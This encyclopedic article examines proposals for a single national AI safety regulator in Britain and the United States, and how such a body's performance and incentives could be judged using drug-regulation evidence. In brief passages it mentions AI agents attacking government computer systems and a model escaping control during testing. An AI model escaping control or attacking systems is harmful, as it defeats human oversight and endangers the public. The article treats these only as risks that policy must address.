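# Accountability and performance of a single national AI safety regulator

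## What a single national AI safety regulator is

A single national AI safety regulator is a public body with exclusive power, within one country, to make and enforce safety rules for a defined class of AI models. Most proposals cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which laws often define by the amount of computing power used to train them. The companies that train these models are called frontier developers. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has such a regulator. Each has a public institute that tests models with the developers' consent, as well as older agencies that deal with AI in their own fields. In 2026, legislators in both countries debated whether to add a body with authority over the models themselves. The EU AI Office and Spain's AESIA are public bodies already responsible for enforcing AI law.

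### The powers that make a regulator

A regulator differs from other expert bodies in its power to compel firms. It can write legally binding rules. It can license, so that a firm may not train or release a model without its approval. It can inspect by demanding documents, entering premises and testing models, with or without the developer's consent. It can punish breaches, usually with fines, and in an emergency it can stop an activity before anyone has proved a breach. Many regulators lack one or two of these powers, but a regulator needs at least some power to make rules and some power to enforce them.

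A recent British design comes close to the full set. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, proposes a new statutory regulator. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, that regulator could require independent verification of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control.

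A single national AI safety regulator has exclusive jurisdiction over one class of risk. A data protection authority could still fine a frontier developer for leaking personal records, and a competition authority could still block its merger, because privacy and market power are different risks. The regulator is no longer single if another body can also give orders to the same firm about the same danger. This boundary is harder to draw in practice, because a model that can break into computer networks is a problem of both AI safety and cybersecurity. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes an amendment from Lord Birt, a member of the House of Lords, that would create one Office for Cyber Resilience with a wide remit. If Parliament set up that office beside an AI safety regulator, both could claim jurisdiction over the same model. In a federal country, national law must also displace state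 AI safety laws, or a developer would answer to several authorities at once.

### Bodies that are not single regulators

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests frontier models and researches their risks, but has no coercive power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give the institute access to models before release, disclose incidents, or act when its assessment differs from theirs. In a mid-2026 House of Lords debate, transcribed by Westminster Brief, one peer noted that AISI was the only non-American government body to test Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. AISI depended on Anthropic's permission for that access. The same peer feared that a later government could close the institute overnight, since it is only a unit within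 a department, and proposed establishing it by statute. That would make the institute more secure, but it would still test and advise rather than regulate. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours an independent technical body of this kind that stays out of regulation.

The American counterpart, currently named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in the Commerce Department. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

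Coordinating bodies work with other regulators, which remain responsible for regulating firms. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the authorities for data protection, competition, finance and communications. They share knowledge and form common views, but each keeps its own powers.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has proposed something more ambitious in his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which would create an AI Authority. The functions described below would make it a strong coordinator of other regulators, which would keep their jurisdiction, although people often cite the bill as the model of a single regulator and Holmes himself has recalled it that way. In the 2023 version, which UK Parliament published, the Authority's first functions are to ensure that existing regulators take account of AI and that their approaches align. Holmes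 reintroduced the bill in 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025 including establishment of AI Authority* (2025) lists monitoring AI risks and accrediting independent AI auditors among the Authority's other functions. Accreditation is a kind of licensing, but it applies to auditors. The bill also lets the minister, after consultation, change the Authority's functions or dissolve it.

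Sector regulators have coercive power, each in its own field. Britain has at least 13 with remits that involve AI. Three, covering equality, data protection and communications, gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that their powers begin when somebody deploys an AI system, and that they cannot approve or refuse a new AI product in advance.

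### Hard cases

One agency could license many private verifiers, non-government organisations that check whether developers meet a safety standard. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, released a draft bill in June 2026 that worked this way. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, licensed Independent Verification Organizations would audit large developers twice a year. The Commerce Department's centre would set standards and oversee the auditors, with $100 million a year in funding. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, but no federal agency could veto a model's release.

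Several organisations would do the inspecting under this scheme, but jurisdiction is still single if one agency writes the standard and can revoke a verifier's licence. The verifiers are then effectively that agency's contractors. Jurisdiction would not be single if verifiers could choose among standards or write their own. The draft's centre is more clearly single than it is a regulator, because it would govern auditors firmly but developers mostly indirectly.

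The Commons committee's plan raises a different difficulty because it divides the rule-making. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. Most regulators work under aims set by others, so this still counts as a single regulator as long as no other body can turn the ministers' limits into orders to firms.

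The independent committee that leading AI companies have promised is not a regulator, because it may embarrass a company that breaks its word but has no legal power to compel one. The promise is part of an accord that the companies and President Trump signed in late September 2026, which Trump called morally binding. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, lists the promises as internal controls and teams to monitor the models' capabilities, outside auditors, and the committee, which would oversee those teams. The companies want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

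A minister can also regulate directly. In October 2026 the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A ministry with such powers would do a regulator's work without a separate body between the politician and the firm, which changes who can hold whom to account.

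### The chain of delegation

Voters elect a legislature, the legislature (often through a minister) gives an AI safety regulator its powers, and the regulator directs firms. Political scientists call this a chain of delegation. Economists describe each link as a relation between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out, knows more about it, and has their own aims. The link between regulator and firm is looser than the others, because the regulator does not hire the frontier developer and the developer's managers also answer to shareholders, whose wishes may conflict with the regulator's. The law makes the firm a partial agent of the public by giving it duties.

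Two problems, hidden information and hidden action, recur at every link. Hidden information is what the agent knows and the principal does not. A voter cannot tell which candidate understands AI, a legislature cannot tell whether a regulator that asks for more staff needs them, and a regulator may not know what an unreleased model can do. Hidden action is what the agent does without the principal seeing it. A legislator can quietly weaken a bill in committee, an inspector can accept a company's paperwork without running a test, and a developer can shorten its safety checks to meet a launch date. The problems compound because each principal learns about the lower links mostly from the reports of the agent directly below. Having a single regulator makes this worse, because the legislature has no second agency doing the same job to compare it with.

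Public choice, the school of thought that starts from these problems, studies politics and government on the assumption that officials, voters and firms pursue their own interests, as economists assume buyers and sellers do. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, is a founding text of the field. Public choice scholars study what a reasonably decent official, not just a corrupt one, will do when the public interest conflicts with the official's budget, career or wish for a quiet life. They also don't assume that a selfless government will be ready to repair a market failure. The weakness of the approach is that it can take the assumption of self-interest too far, since officials also have professional pride and beliefs about their work. Evidence is needed to establish how much each motive influences regulators.

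### Why AI strains the chain

The few firms that build frontier models hold most of the knowledge about them. Developers told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence it took showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Outside evaluators have no guaranteed access. Former employees described contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can keep staff from speaking up. A regulator would therefore get its information largely from the companies it oversees. Britain has the further problem that most of the leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States or China, outside its jurisdiction.

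The technology also changes faster than the law. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, warned the Lords against repeating the experience of the Online Safety Act, which he said people would still be discussing after seven years. A legislature that can rarely revise its instructions must write them broadly, which leaves more to the regulator's discretion.

Rare but very large harms make this problem worse, because principals usually judge agents by results. In a hypothetical case, a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 3 per cent chance. The careful developer has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe (0.99 to the power of ten), and the careless one about 74 per cent. An observer who began with even odds on whether a given developer was careful would learn almost nothing from ten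 quiet years, since the chance would rise only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.74), or 55 per cent. A legislature faces the same difficulty when it tries to judge its regulator by a clean record. Waiting for a failure doesn't solve the problem either, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it run) and others copy them widely, nobody can reliably recall the model.

Smaller incidents give some information. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) cites reports from autumn 2026 of AI agents attacking government computer systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. It is uncertain how well such events predict a catastrophe, but a regulator that hears of all of them knows far more than one that waits for a disaster.

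### The case for a single regulator, and the British reply

Holmes (2026) contends that many regulators, each expert in its own field and none in AI, amount in practice to no competent regulator. He cites research from the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89 per cent of the public supported an independent regulator, though this does not show that people prefer one body to thirteen.

Two parliamentary committees have since gone further than his bill. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, found that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that people harmed where regulation has gaps will get no redress. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, its chair called for one regulator with enforcement powers to set policy and monitor performance. ITPro's *Human rights committee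 calls for new AI safety law* lists codes of practice, transparency requirements and sanctions among the regulator's powers. This regulator would cover the whole AI supply chain, down to employers who use AI to screen job applicants. Only the business committee's proposal, which is aimed at designated high-risk systems, is close to a frontier safety regulator.

The existing regulators disagree with both. They told the human rights committee that they would prefer a coordinating body, because AI is a general-purpose technology and those who know a field regulate it best. They complained mainly about money. The equality commission has had the same £17.1 million budget since 2012, which its chair said amounted to a 35 per cent cut. A larger budget would let regulators hire the staff they lack to enforce existing law on discrimination in hiring, but it would not give them the power to examine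 a frontier model before release. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines. She said that many bodies deal with the effects of medicines, but every developed country still has a specific medicines regulator.

In the Lords, Harper opposed a single regulator and wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles, balanced against their duties to promote growth. Another peer feared that compliance costs would protect rich incumbents from new competitors, and took Anthropic's decision to submit Mythos to AISI as proof that companies have commercial reasons to be safe. A third drew the opposite lesson, because the next developer to build something as dangerous might not be as careful. Anthropic's decision shows that voluntary safety is possible, but it doesn't settle the argument, because the case for compulsion rests on how the least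 careful company would act.

### The White House framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), issued on 20 March, is the clearest official rejection of a single regulator. It recommends that Congress not create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and instead rely on existing agencies with expertise in their sectors and on industry-led standards. This recommendation appears among measures to remove barriers to innovation. The framework also shows a distrust of government power itself, asking Congress to stop the government from coercing AI providers into altering content for partisan ends.

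The framework also says that states should not regulate AI development, because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. Sector agencies can supervise AI in banks or hospitals, but training a frontier model falls outside any sector. With the states excluded and no new federal rule-maker, training would be governed mainly by industry standards. The framework's one provision aimed at frontier models asks national security agencies to understand the models' capabilities and plan for the dangers, in consultation with developers. Whether that is enough depends on the source of the danger. Sector agencies can address harm from particular uses, but a model that escapes control during testing does harm before it has any customers.

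The administration's own position then shifted. By July, PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) relayed a report that officials were exploring an AI safety regulator after complaints about recent curbs on new models. When the White House announced the September accord and an executive order, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised cooperation with AI companies rather than regulation. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judge in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of their AI effort is still unclear.

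### Where the British debate stands

British governments have relied on existing regulators for a decade. In May 2024 the parliamentary Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called this sectoral approach right. Later that year the new Labour government promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not yet introduced a bill to impose them. Holmes's bill had its first reading in the Lords on 4 March 2025, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no later stage.

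Ministers sent mixed signals in the autumn of 2026. At the Labour Party conference in late September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier model in Britain. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought this overstated, because a developer can license its training material, and one without a licence usually risks a civil suit. On 12 October, 界面's *英国政府拟强制前沿人工智能企业报告安全风险并接受监测* (2026), a Chinese news article, relayed reports that the government planned to make frontier developers submit safety reports and accept monitoring, and that Narayan was ready to legislate. The cyber bill's new clause followed. But according to Mondaq, the government resisted a single regulator in the debates on that bill. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human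 Rights* records that the government's deadline for answering the human rights committee passed with no commitments.

At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that AI was close to being able to improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his response, which is to chair a Cabinet committee on AI and seek international agreement on four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage their risks. For now, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluating their models.

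## What good performance means and how to measure it

A legislature that creates an AI safety regulator must decide what counts as success. Evaluators of public bodies usually separate inputs, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are what a regulator receives, such as money, staff and computing power. Outputs are what it produces, such as rules, inspections and decisions on models. Outcomes are changes in the world, which for this regulator means the harm it prevents and the benefits of AI it leaves intact.

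Inputs are the easiest to count, but a larger budget does not by itself make any model safer. Outputs such as refusals are ambiguous. A regulator that refuses no models may be lax, or developers may be holding back their worst models because they expect a refusal. Outcomes matter most but are the hardest to measure, because that requires estimating what would have happened without the regulator.

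### The approval rule

A regulator that licenses models can make two mistakes. A wrongful approval lets through a dangerous model, and a wrongful refusal blocks or delays a safe one. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm of a wrongful approval and D the cost of a wrongful refusal. Approving the model has an expected cost of pH, because the harm follows only if the model is dangerous. Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)D, because society loses something only if the model was safe. Approval is the better choice when

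pH < (1 − p)D, or equivalently p < D / (D + H).

If the possible harm H is 100 and the loss from refusal D is 5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent. The regulator should therefore refuse a model that is 95 per cent likely to be safe, because its 5 per cent chance of being unsafe is above the threshold. If the possible harm rises to 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent. If the harm stays at 100 but the loss from refusal rises to 20, the threshold is 16.7 per cent.

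Even a regulator that applies the rule perfectly will therefore occasionally approve a dangerous model, and most of the models it narrowly refuses will be safe. A critic who counts only one of these two kinds of error can make almost any regulator look bad.

A regulator can also postpone its decision and test further, which is easiest to justify in close cases. In the example, a test that settled the question would be worth up to 4.8 units to a regulator exactly at the threshold. If p were 1 per cent, the test would be worth only 1 unit, because that would be the expected loss from approving the model without it.

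The rule does not determine H and D. People disagree about how to weigh a small chance of disaster against a probable benefit, and ministers would make that judgement under the Commons committee's plan.

### Error rates that fit the danger

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale, has faced the same two errors for decades. By convention, a drug trial should have no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a drug that does not work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that limit should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases if trial designers also weighed the harm of rejecting a drug that works. The best limit was 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which makes the usual standard far too strict, and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer, which makes it somewhat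 too lax.

The working paper of the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method, which measures the harm of a wrong decision per patient on a scale where 1 is death. Approving a useless drug counts as 0.07, the average burden of side effects from medical treatment in the United States. Refusing a drug that works counts as the severity of the disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The method assumes that each drug has an even chance of working before the trial. It calculates the trial size and pass mark that give the lowest expected harm, including harm from delay while the trial runs.

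Under the approval rule, with D = 0.71 and H = 0.07, a drug for pancreatic cancer should pass as long as the chance that it is useless is below 91 per cent. For prostate cancer the threshold is 42 per cent. (The 2.5 per cent limit refers instead to the chance that a useless drug would pass its trial.) The exact figures are uncertain because they use a single value for the side effects of every drug, and some cancer treatments are much more toxic than the average medicine.

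The method also works in reverse. Montazerhodjat and Lo took a conventional trial, with the 2.5 per cent limit and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a drug that works, and found that it would suit a disease with a severity of only 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. An auditor could do something similar if an AI safety regulator recorded its estimate of p for each decision. The decisions would show how heavily the regulator weighed each error, and the legislature could compare those weights with its own.

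### Counting what never reached the market

Wrongful refusals are easy to overlook because patients don't know what they missed when a drug never goes on sale. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to estimate the loss from a 1962 law that required firms to prove a new drug was effective as well as safe. The law also removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's review.

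Firms introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To isolate the effect of the law, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the entire shortfall of 25 a year to the law. A comparison with Britain supported his conclusion. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

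Consumers would have gained from this decline if the missing drugs were worthless. Peltzman therefore examined expert judgements, including the American Medical Association's drug evaluations. By his deliberately broad count, these cast doubt on 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 and 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share of doubtful drugs fell, but he calculated that waste on them offset roughly the same fraction of the benefit from new drugs in both periods. He concluded that the law had worked much like an arbitrary quota, removing good drugs along with bad ones, at a net cost to consumers equivalent to a 5–10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

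The fall in new drugs is clearer than the harm it caused. The model uses only 15 annual observations. The article also leaves out drug safety, so it doesn't count any injuries the law prevented by requiring stricter trials. The harm from delay varies greatly with circumstances. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study, estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

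An AI safety regulator could copy Peltzman's comparison with Britain more easily than the rest of his design. If it refuses or delays a model that another country allows, evaluators can observe what the model does there. They would also need a record of applications that developers withdrew, since a demanding regulator can stop a product without formally refusing it.

### Why a clean record proves little

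Disasters are too rare to be the main measure of performance. In the earlier example of a careful and a careless developer, ten quiet years favour the safer hypothesis by only 1.2 to 1 (0.90 / 0.74). It would take about 113 quiet years for the odds to reach 10 to 1. A catastrophe is more informative, but it favours the riskier hypothesis by only 3 to 1, so a legislature could easily dismiss a good regulator that had been unlucky.

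The FDA's best-known success shows how a good result can mislead. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, never went on general sale in the United States. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA had not rejected the drug. It was still reviewing the application when news of the birth defects arrived, and might well have approved it. The delay was valuable because it gave the evidence time to appear, but it does not prove that the FDA's tests would have found the danger.

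Less dramatic failures are also scarce. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* argues that withdrawals of drugs from the market are too rare to measure safety well, and that factors other than safety influence them. It proposes measuring how often and how soon drugs receive the most serious label warnings instead. These warnings are more frequent, so they provide more data. But they depend partly on the regulator's vigilance, so an increase can mean either that approvals have become worse or that monitoring has improved.

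### Deadlines and the unmeasured task

Time to decision is much easier to measure than safety. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why rewarding the measurable part of a job can make overall performance worse. Suppose a reviewer divides the week between finishing files and looking for hidden dangers, and the employer can measure only finished files. A bonus for each file pays the reviewer more for time spent on files, so the reviewer spends less time looking for dangers. If both tasks matter, the best bonus may be small or zero, because a reviewer on a flat salary has no financial reason to neglect either task.

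The FDA has worked under this kind of pressure since 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies user fees in exchange for faster reviews. The FDA agreed to decide 90 per cent of applications on time. The target was 12 months for standard drugs, later cut to 10, and six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments. If it missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cites a 2022 estimate that the fees pay for 65 per cent of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates the fees with the industry every five years.

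Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The FDA replied that their data contained errors. Carpenter accepted some corrections, said the FDA's own records also had mistakes, and recalculated the results. In the revised figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 per cent chance of a severe safety problem, compared with 5 per cent for the others.

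In a larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline applied, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. No such peak existed before the deadlines. They also studied the later history of 337 drugs, allowing for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new serious warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Their explanation, which resembles Holmström and Milgrom's, is that everyone can see a missed deadline and the penalty comes quickly, while the consequences of a poor decision are uncertain and may take years to appear.

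The FDA's analysts later reached a different result. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) examined 219 drugs from the agency's internal database and found no association between the timing of approval and later withdrawals or serious warnings. Its sample begins with applications from November 1997, so it omits the first five years of deadlines, and its 11 withdrawals are too few to rule out a moderate effect. There is strong evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, but the evidence that they made those drugs less safe is suggestive and still disputed.

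Regulators can also rush decisions without a formal target. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that 18.6 per cent of drug approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the monthly average for the rest of the year. Drugs approved in December had more reported adverse effects, and neither greater complexity nor the timing of companies' applications explained the surge. Cohen and colleagues suspect that regulators want to finish pending work, and that they lean towards approval because the public can count approvals immediately. They estimated that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not estimate how many patients benefited from getting drugs sooner, so the net effect is unknown.

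### Measures that do not wait for a disaster

Near misses, dangerous events that stop short of serious harm, provide far more data than catastrophes. Suppose that 100 near misses occur for every catastrophe. A yearly catastrophe risk of 1 per cent then implies about one near miss a year, and a risk of 3 per cent implies about three. If a regulator recorded ten near misses in ten years, the evidence would favour the lower risk by about 8,000 to 1. This calculation assumes that near misses occur independently, that they have the same causes as catastrophes, and that developers report them consistently. If the regulator punishes every report, developers will send fewer, and the falling number will look like progress. The regulator therefore needs to compare developers' reports with other evidence, such as system logs and the findings of outside researchers.

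Repeat checks test the regulator's judgement by having a second team assess a random sample of past approvals and refusals without knowing the original decisions. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar check for drugs, in which some approvals from busy periods get a second review before they become final. AI is well suited to repeat checks because a regulator can keep an exact copy of a model and test it again years later with better methods. Agreement between the two teams is weaker evidence than disagreement, since teams with the same training and tools may miss the same dangers.

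Planted test cases measure errors more directly. An outside body hides a dangerous ability in a model, mixes that model in with genuine cases, and records whether the assessors find the ability. Harmless models that look suspicious can test for wrongful refusals in the same way. If the assessors catch 12 of 20 planted dangers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true success rate runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. Twenty cases are therefore enough to distinguish a poor regulator from an excellent one, but not a good one from a very good one. The main weakness is that testers can plant only dangers they have thought of.

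Time to decision is still worth measuring, because delay does harm. The FDA studies are a reason to publish the full distribution of review times, since an average would hide a cluster of approvals just before the deadline. A legislature could notice such a cluster within a few years and order repeat checks on those decisions.

### From drugs to frontier models

The approval rule applies to both drugs and AI, but its numbers are much harder to estimate for AI. A drug has a fixed chemical composition, and a trial compares patients who take it with patients who do not. Frontier models have no equivalent standard trial. Their developers also keep changing them, and a model that was safe in a chat window may become dangerous when someone connects it to new tools. An estimate of p therefore applies to a particular version under particular conditions, and the regulator has to revise it when either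 changes.

It is also less obvious when the regulator should decide. The AI Now Institute notes that companies cannot market a drug without FDA approval, which gives the FDA a clear point at which to decide, while many companies build AI systems for their own use or adapt systems that others have built. A rule that applied only at public release would miss dangers that arise during training or internal use.

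The lesson from Isakov and colleagues that a regulator should not set a single pass mark for every model carries over more easily. Publishing a model's weights raises H, because nobody can recall them, so it should lower the acceptable p. A model that offers a large benefit unavailable elsewhere has a higher D and can justify more risk.

Statistical studies of past approvals will be of little use for a long time. A regulator that reviewed 20 frontier models a year would need about 17 years to accumulate as many cases as the 337 drugs in the 2012 study, and by then new models would differ greatly from the early ones. Forecasts could give quicker feedback. Before approving a model, the regulator could record the probability that, for example, outsiders will defeat its safeguards within six months. If the regulator puts that probability at 10 per cent for each of 50 models and outsiders defeat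 the safeguards of 20, it has been badly overconfident in the safeguards. Accurate forecasts would still be only indirect evidence about its judgement of catastrophic risks, which may have different causes.

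## The regulator's own incentives

A regulator with excellent tests will still make bad decisions if what its officials personally gain or lose doesn't match the benefits and harms to the public. Scholars disagree about what officials want, and those motives affect whether an AI safety regulator is more likely to grow too large, neglect dull work, or approve too little or too much.

### Bigger budgets

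The best-known account comes from the economist William Niskanen. Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, sketched a theory of public bodies that he developed in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. It rests on four premises:

1. Senior officials want salary, perquisites, reputation, power and patronage, all of which grow with their bureau's total budget.
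2. The bureau is the only supplier of its service, and it offers the legislature a whole programme for a whole budget, with no price per unit.
3. Officials know the lowest possible cost of the programme, and the legislature does not.
4. The budget must at least cover the cost of the output that the legislature expects.

Officials will therefore propose the largest programme they can get the legislature to fund. An efficient programme stops growing when one more unit would cost more than it is worth. In Niskanen's model, officials expand the programme past that point and use the surplus from the valuable first units to pay for the wasteful last ones. In his numerical example, competing firms would produce 100 units and the bureau would produce 167.

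A single national AI safety regulator would press to cover more models and to add tests to every application. President Trump made a similar charge against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear reactors, in his May 2025 executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order alleges that the NRC, which bills applicants by the hour, runs long reviews that "maximize fees". It offers no evidence that fees are the motive, although hourly billing does mean that a slow review costs the agency little.

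The link between pay and budgets is weak. *The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy* (Johnson and Libecap, 1994) estimates that a US government agency would have to more than double in size for the salaries of its senior administrative and professional staff to rise by 3.3 per cent relative to those at an agency that did not grow. Congress caps the pay of senior career officials, whatever the size of their agency. Career staff also put up no sustained resistance when Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated airlines. The board's workforce fell from 734 in 1980 to 367 in 1984, but the staff had job guarantees, and most of those who remained moved to another department.

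Officials might still want large budgets for power or prestige. But an early test, *Budget-Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981), found that existing research on government activity supported neither prediction it drew from Niskanen's model. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) calls the later evidence mixed, partly because any test must make an assumption about how closely the legislature watches the budget.

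The findings on pay may not apply to an AI regulator. They come from agencies on a standard government pay scale, and an AI regulator may need freedom to set its own salaries to compete with frontier developers for engineers. If its managers could raise their own pay as the agency grew, Niskanen's first premise would be more realistic.

### Interesting work and professional goals

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, replied to Niskanen in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985). Dollery and Hamburger (1995) say in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* that he set out to demolish the public choice account of bureaucracy and ended up building his own public choice model. Dunleavy's senior officials are also self-interested, but a larger budget is a poor way for them to get what they want, because they do the work of winning the money and junior staff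 receive most of the benefits. They do better by reshaping the organisation into a small unit that advises ministers and handing routine management to others. Senior officials at a regulator might therefore write strategy papers and neglect inspections.

Dunleavy expected regulators to behave more like Niskanen's budget-maximizing bureaus than many other public bodies do. A regulator spends most of any extra money on its own staff and running costs, while a benefits agency passes most of it on to claimants, so a regulator's officials have more to gain from a larger budget.

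Dollery and Hamburger tested both theories on Australian federal bodies. Between 1982–83 and 1991–92, staff in regulatory and tax bodies rose from 16,755 to 25,456, while the total across all bodies fell from 248,138 to 230,030. This growth seems to fit Dunleavy's expectation about regulators, but bodies that spent a larger share of their budget on themselves did not grow faster than others. Dollery and Hamburger thought the Labor government's priorities explained the pattern better.

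Interviews with 77 serving and retired senior civil servants in Britain also cast doubt on Dunleavy's assumptions (Marsh, Smith and Richards, 2000, *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*). Some enjoyed management, and officials tended to do less policy work as they rose. Politicians had played the main part in moving routine work out of departments, a change that Dunleavy's theory attributes largely to officials.

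Johnson and Libecap thought professional goals were a more serious problem than budgets. In 1972 the US Department of Agriculture employed 4,945 foresters and 121 wildlife biologists, nearly all of them in the Forest Service. By 1991 it had 5,399 foresters and 1,159 biologists, and more Forest Service employees were openly opposing the service's timber sales. Some senior officials seemed willing to sacrifice their budgets, and even their jobs, to avoid cutting more timber, the opposite of what Niskanen's theory predicts. An AI safety regulator that recruits mainly from safety research groups will probably favour caution, and one that recruits mainly from product teams will probably favour release, even if nobody is thinking about a later job in industry.

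### Reputation

Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist behind the studies of drug review deadlines, argues that agencies protect their standing with particular audiences, which for the FDA include patients, doctors, drug companies, scientists and politicians. *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2007) attributes much of the FDA's power to a reputation that inspires both praise and fear. The public sees the agency as a protector, and companies know it can keep them out of the world's largest drug market. A good reputation also helps an agency recruit staff and survive political attacks.

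*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) presents a mathematical model of a regulator that guards its reputation for safety. Reversing an approval is damaging, while waiting brings more evidence about the product's dangers. The regulator therefore approves only when the benefit exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of waiting for more information. Organised patients get faster decisions because they can make delay embarrassing. Firms with many past applications also get faster decisions, even if their safety record is below average, because the regulator is less uncertain about them. An AI safety regulator could likewise favour established developers without intending to.

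*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page by critics of the agency, repeats a story from a former FDA official named Miller. In the early 1980s, his team was ready to recommend approving a new form of insulin after four months, though the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. This is only one anecdote, but it fits Carpenter's theory well.

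Concern for its reputation can also make a regulator slow to admit mistakes. Carpenter (2006), in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, pointed out that the FDA office that approved new drugs also had legal authority over them after they went on sale, although it had the least to gain from finding fault with its own decisions. He admitted that this effect is hard to prove, and relied partly on FDA reviewers who told Congress in 1963 and 2004 that colleagues resisted reopening past approvals.

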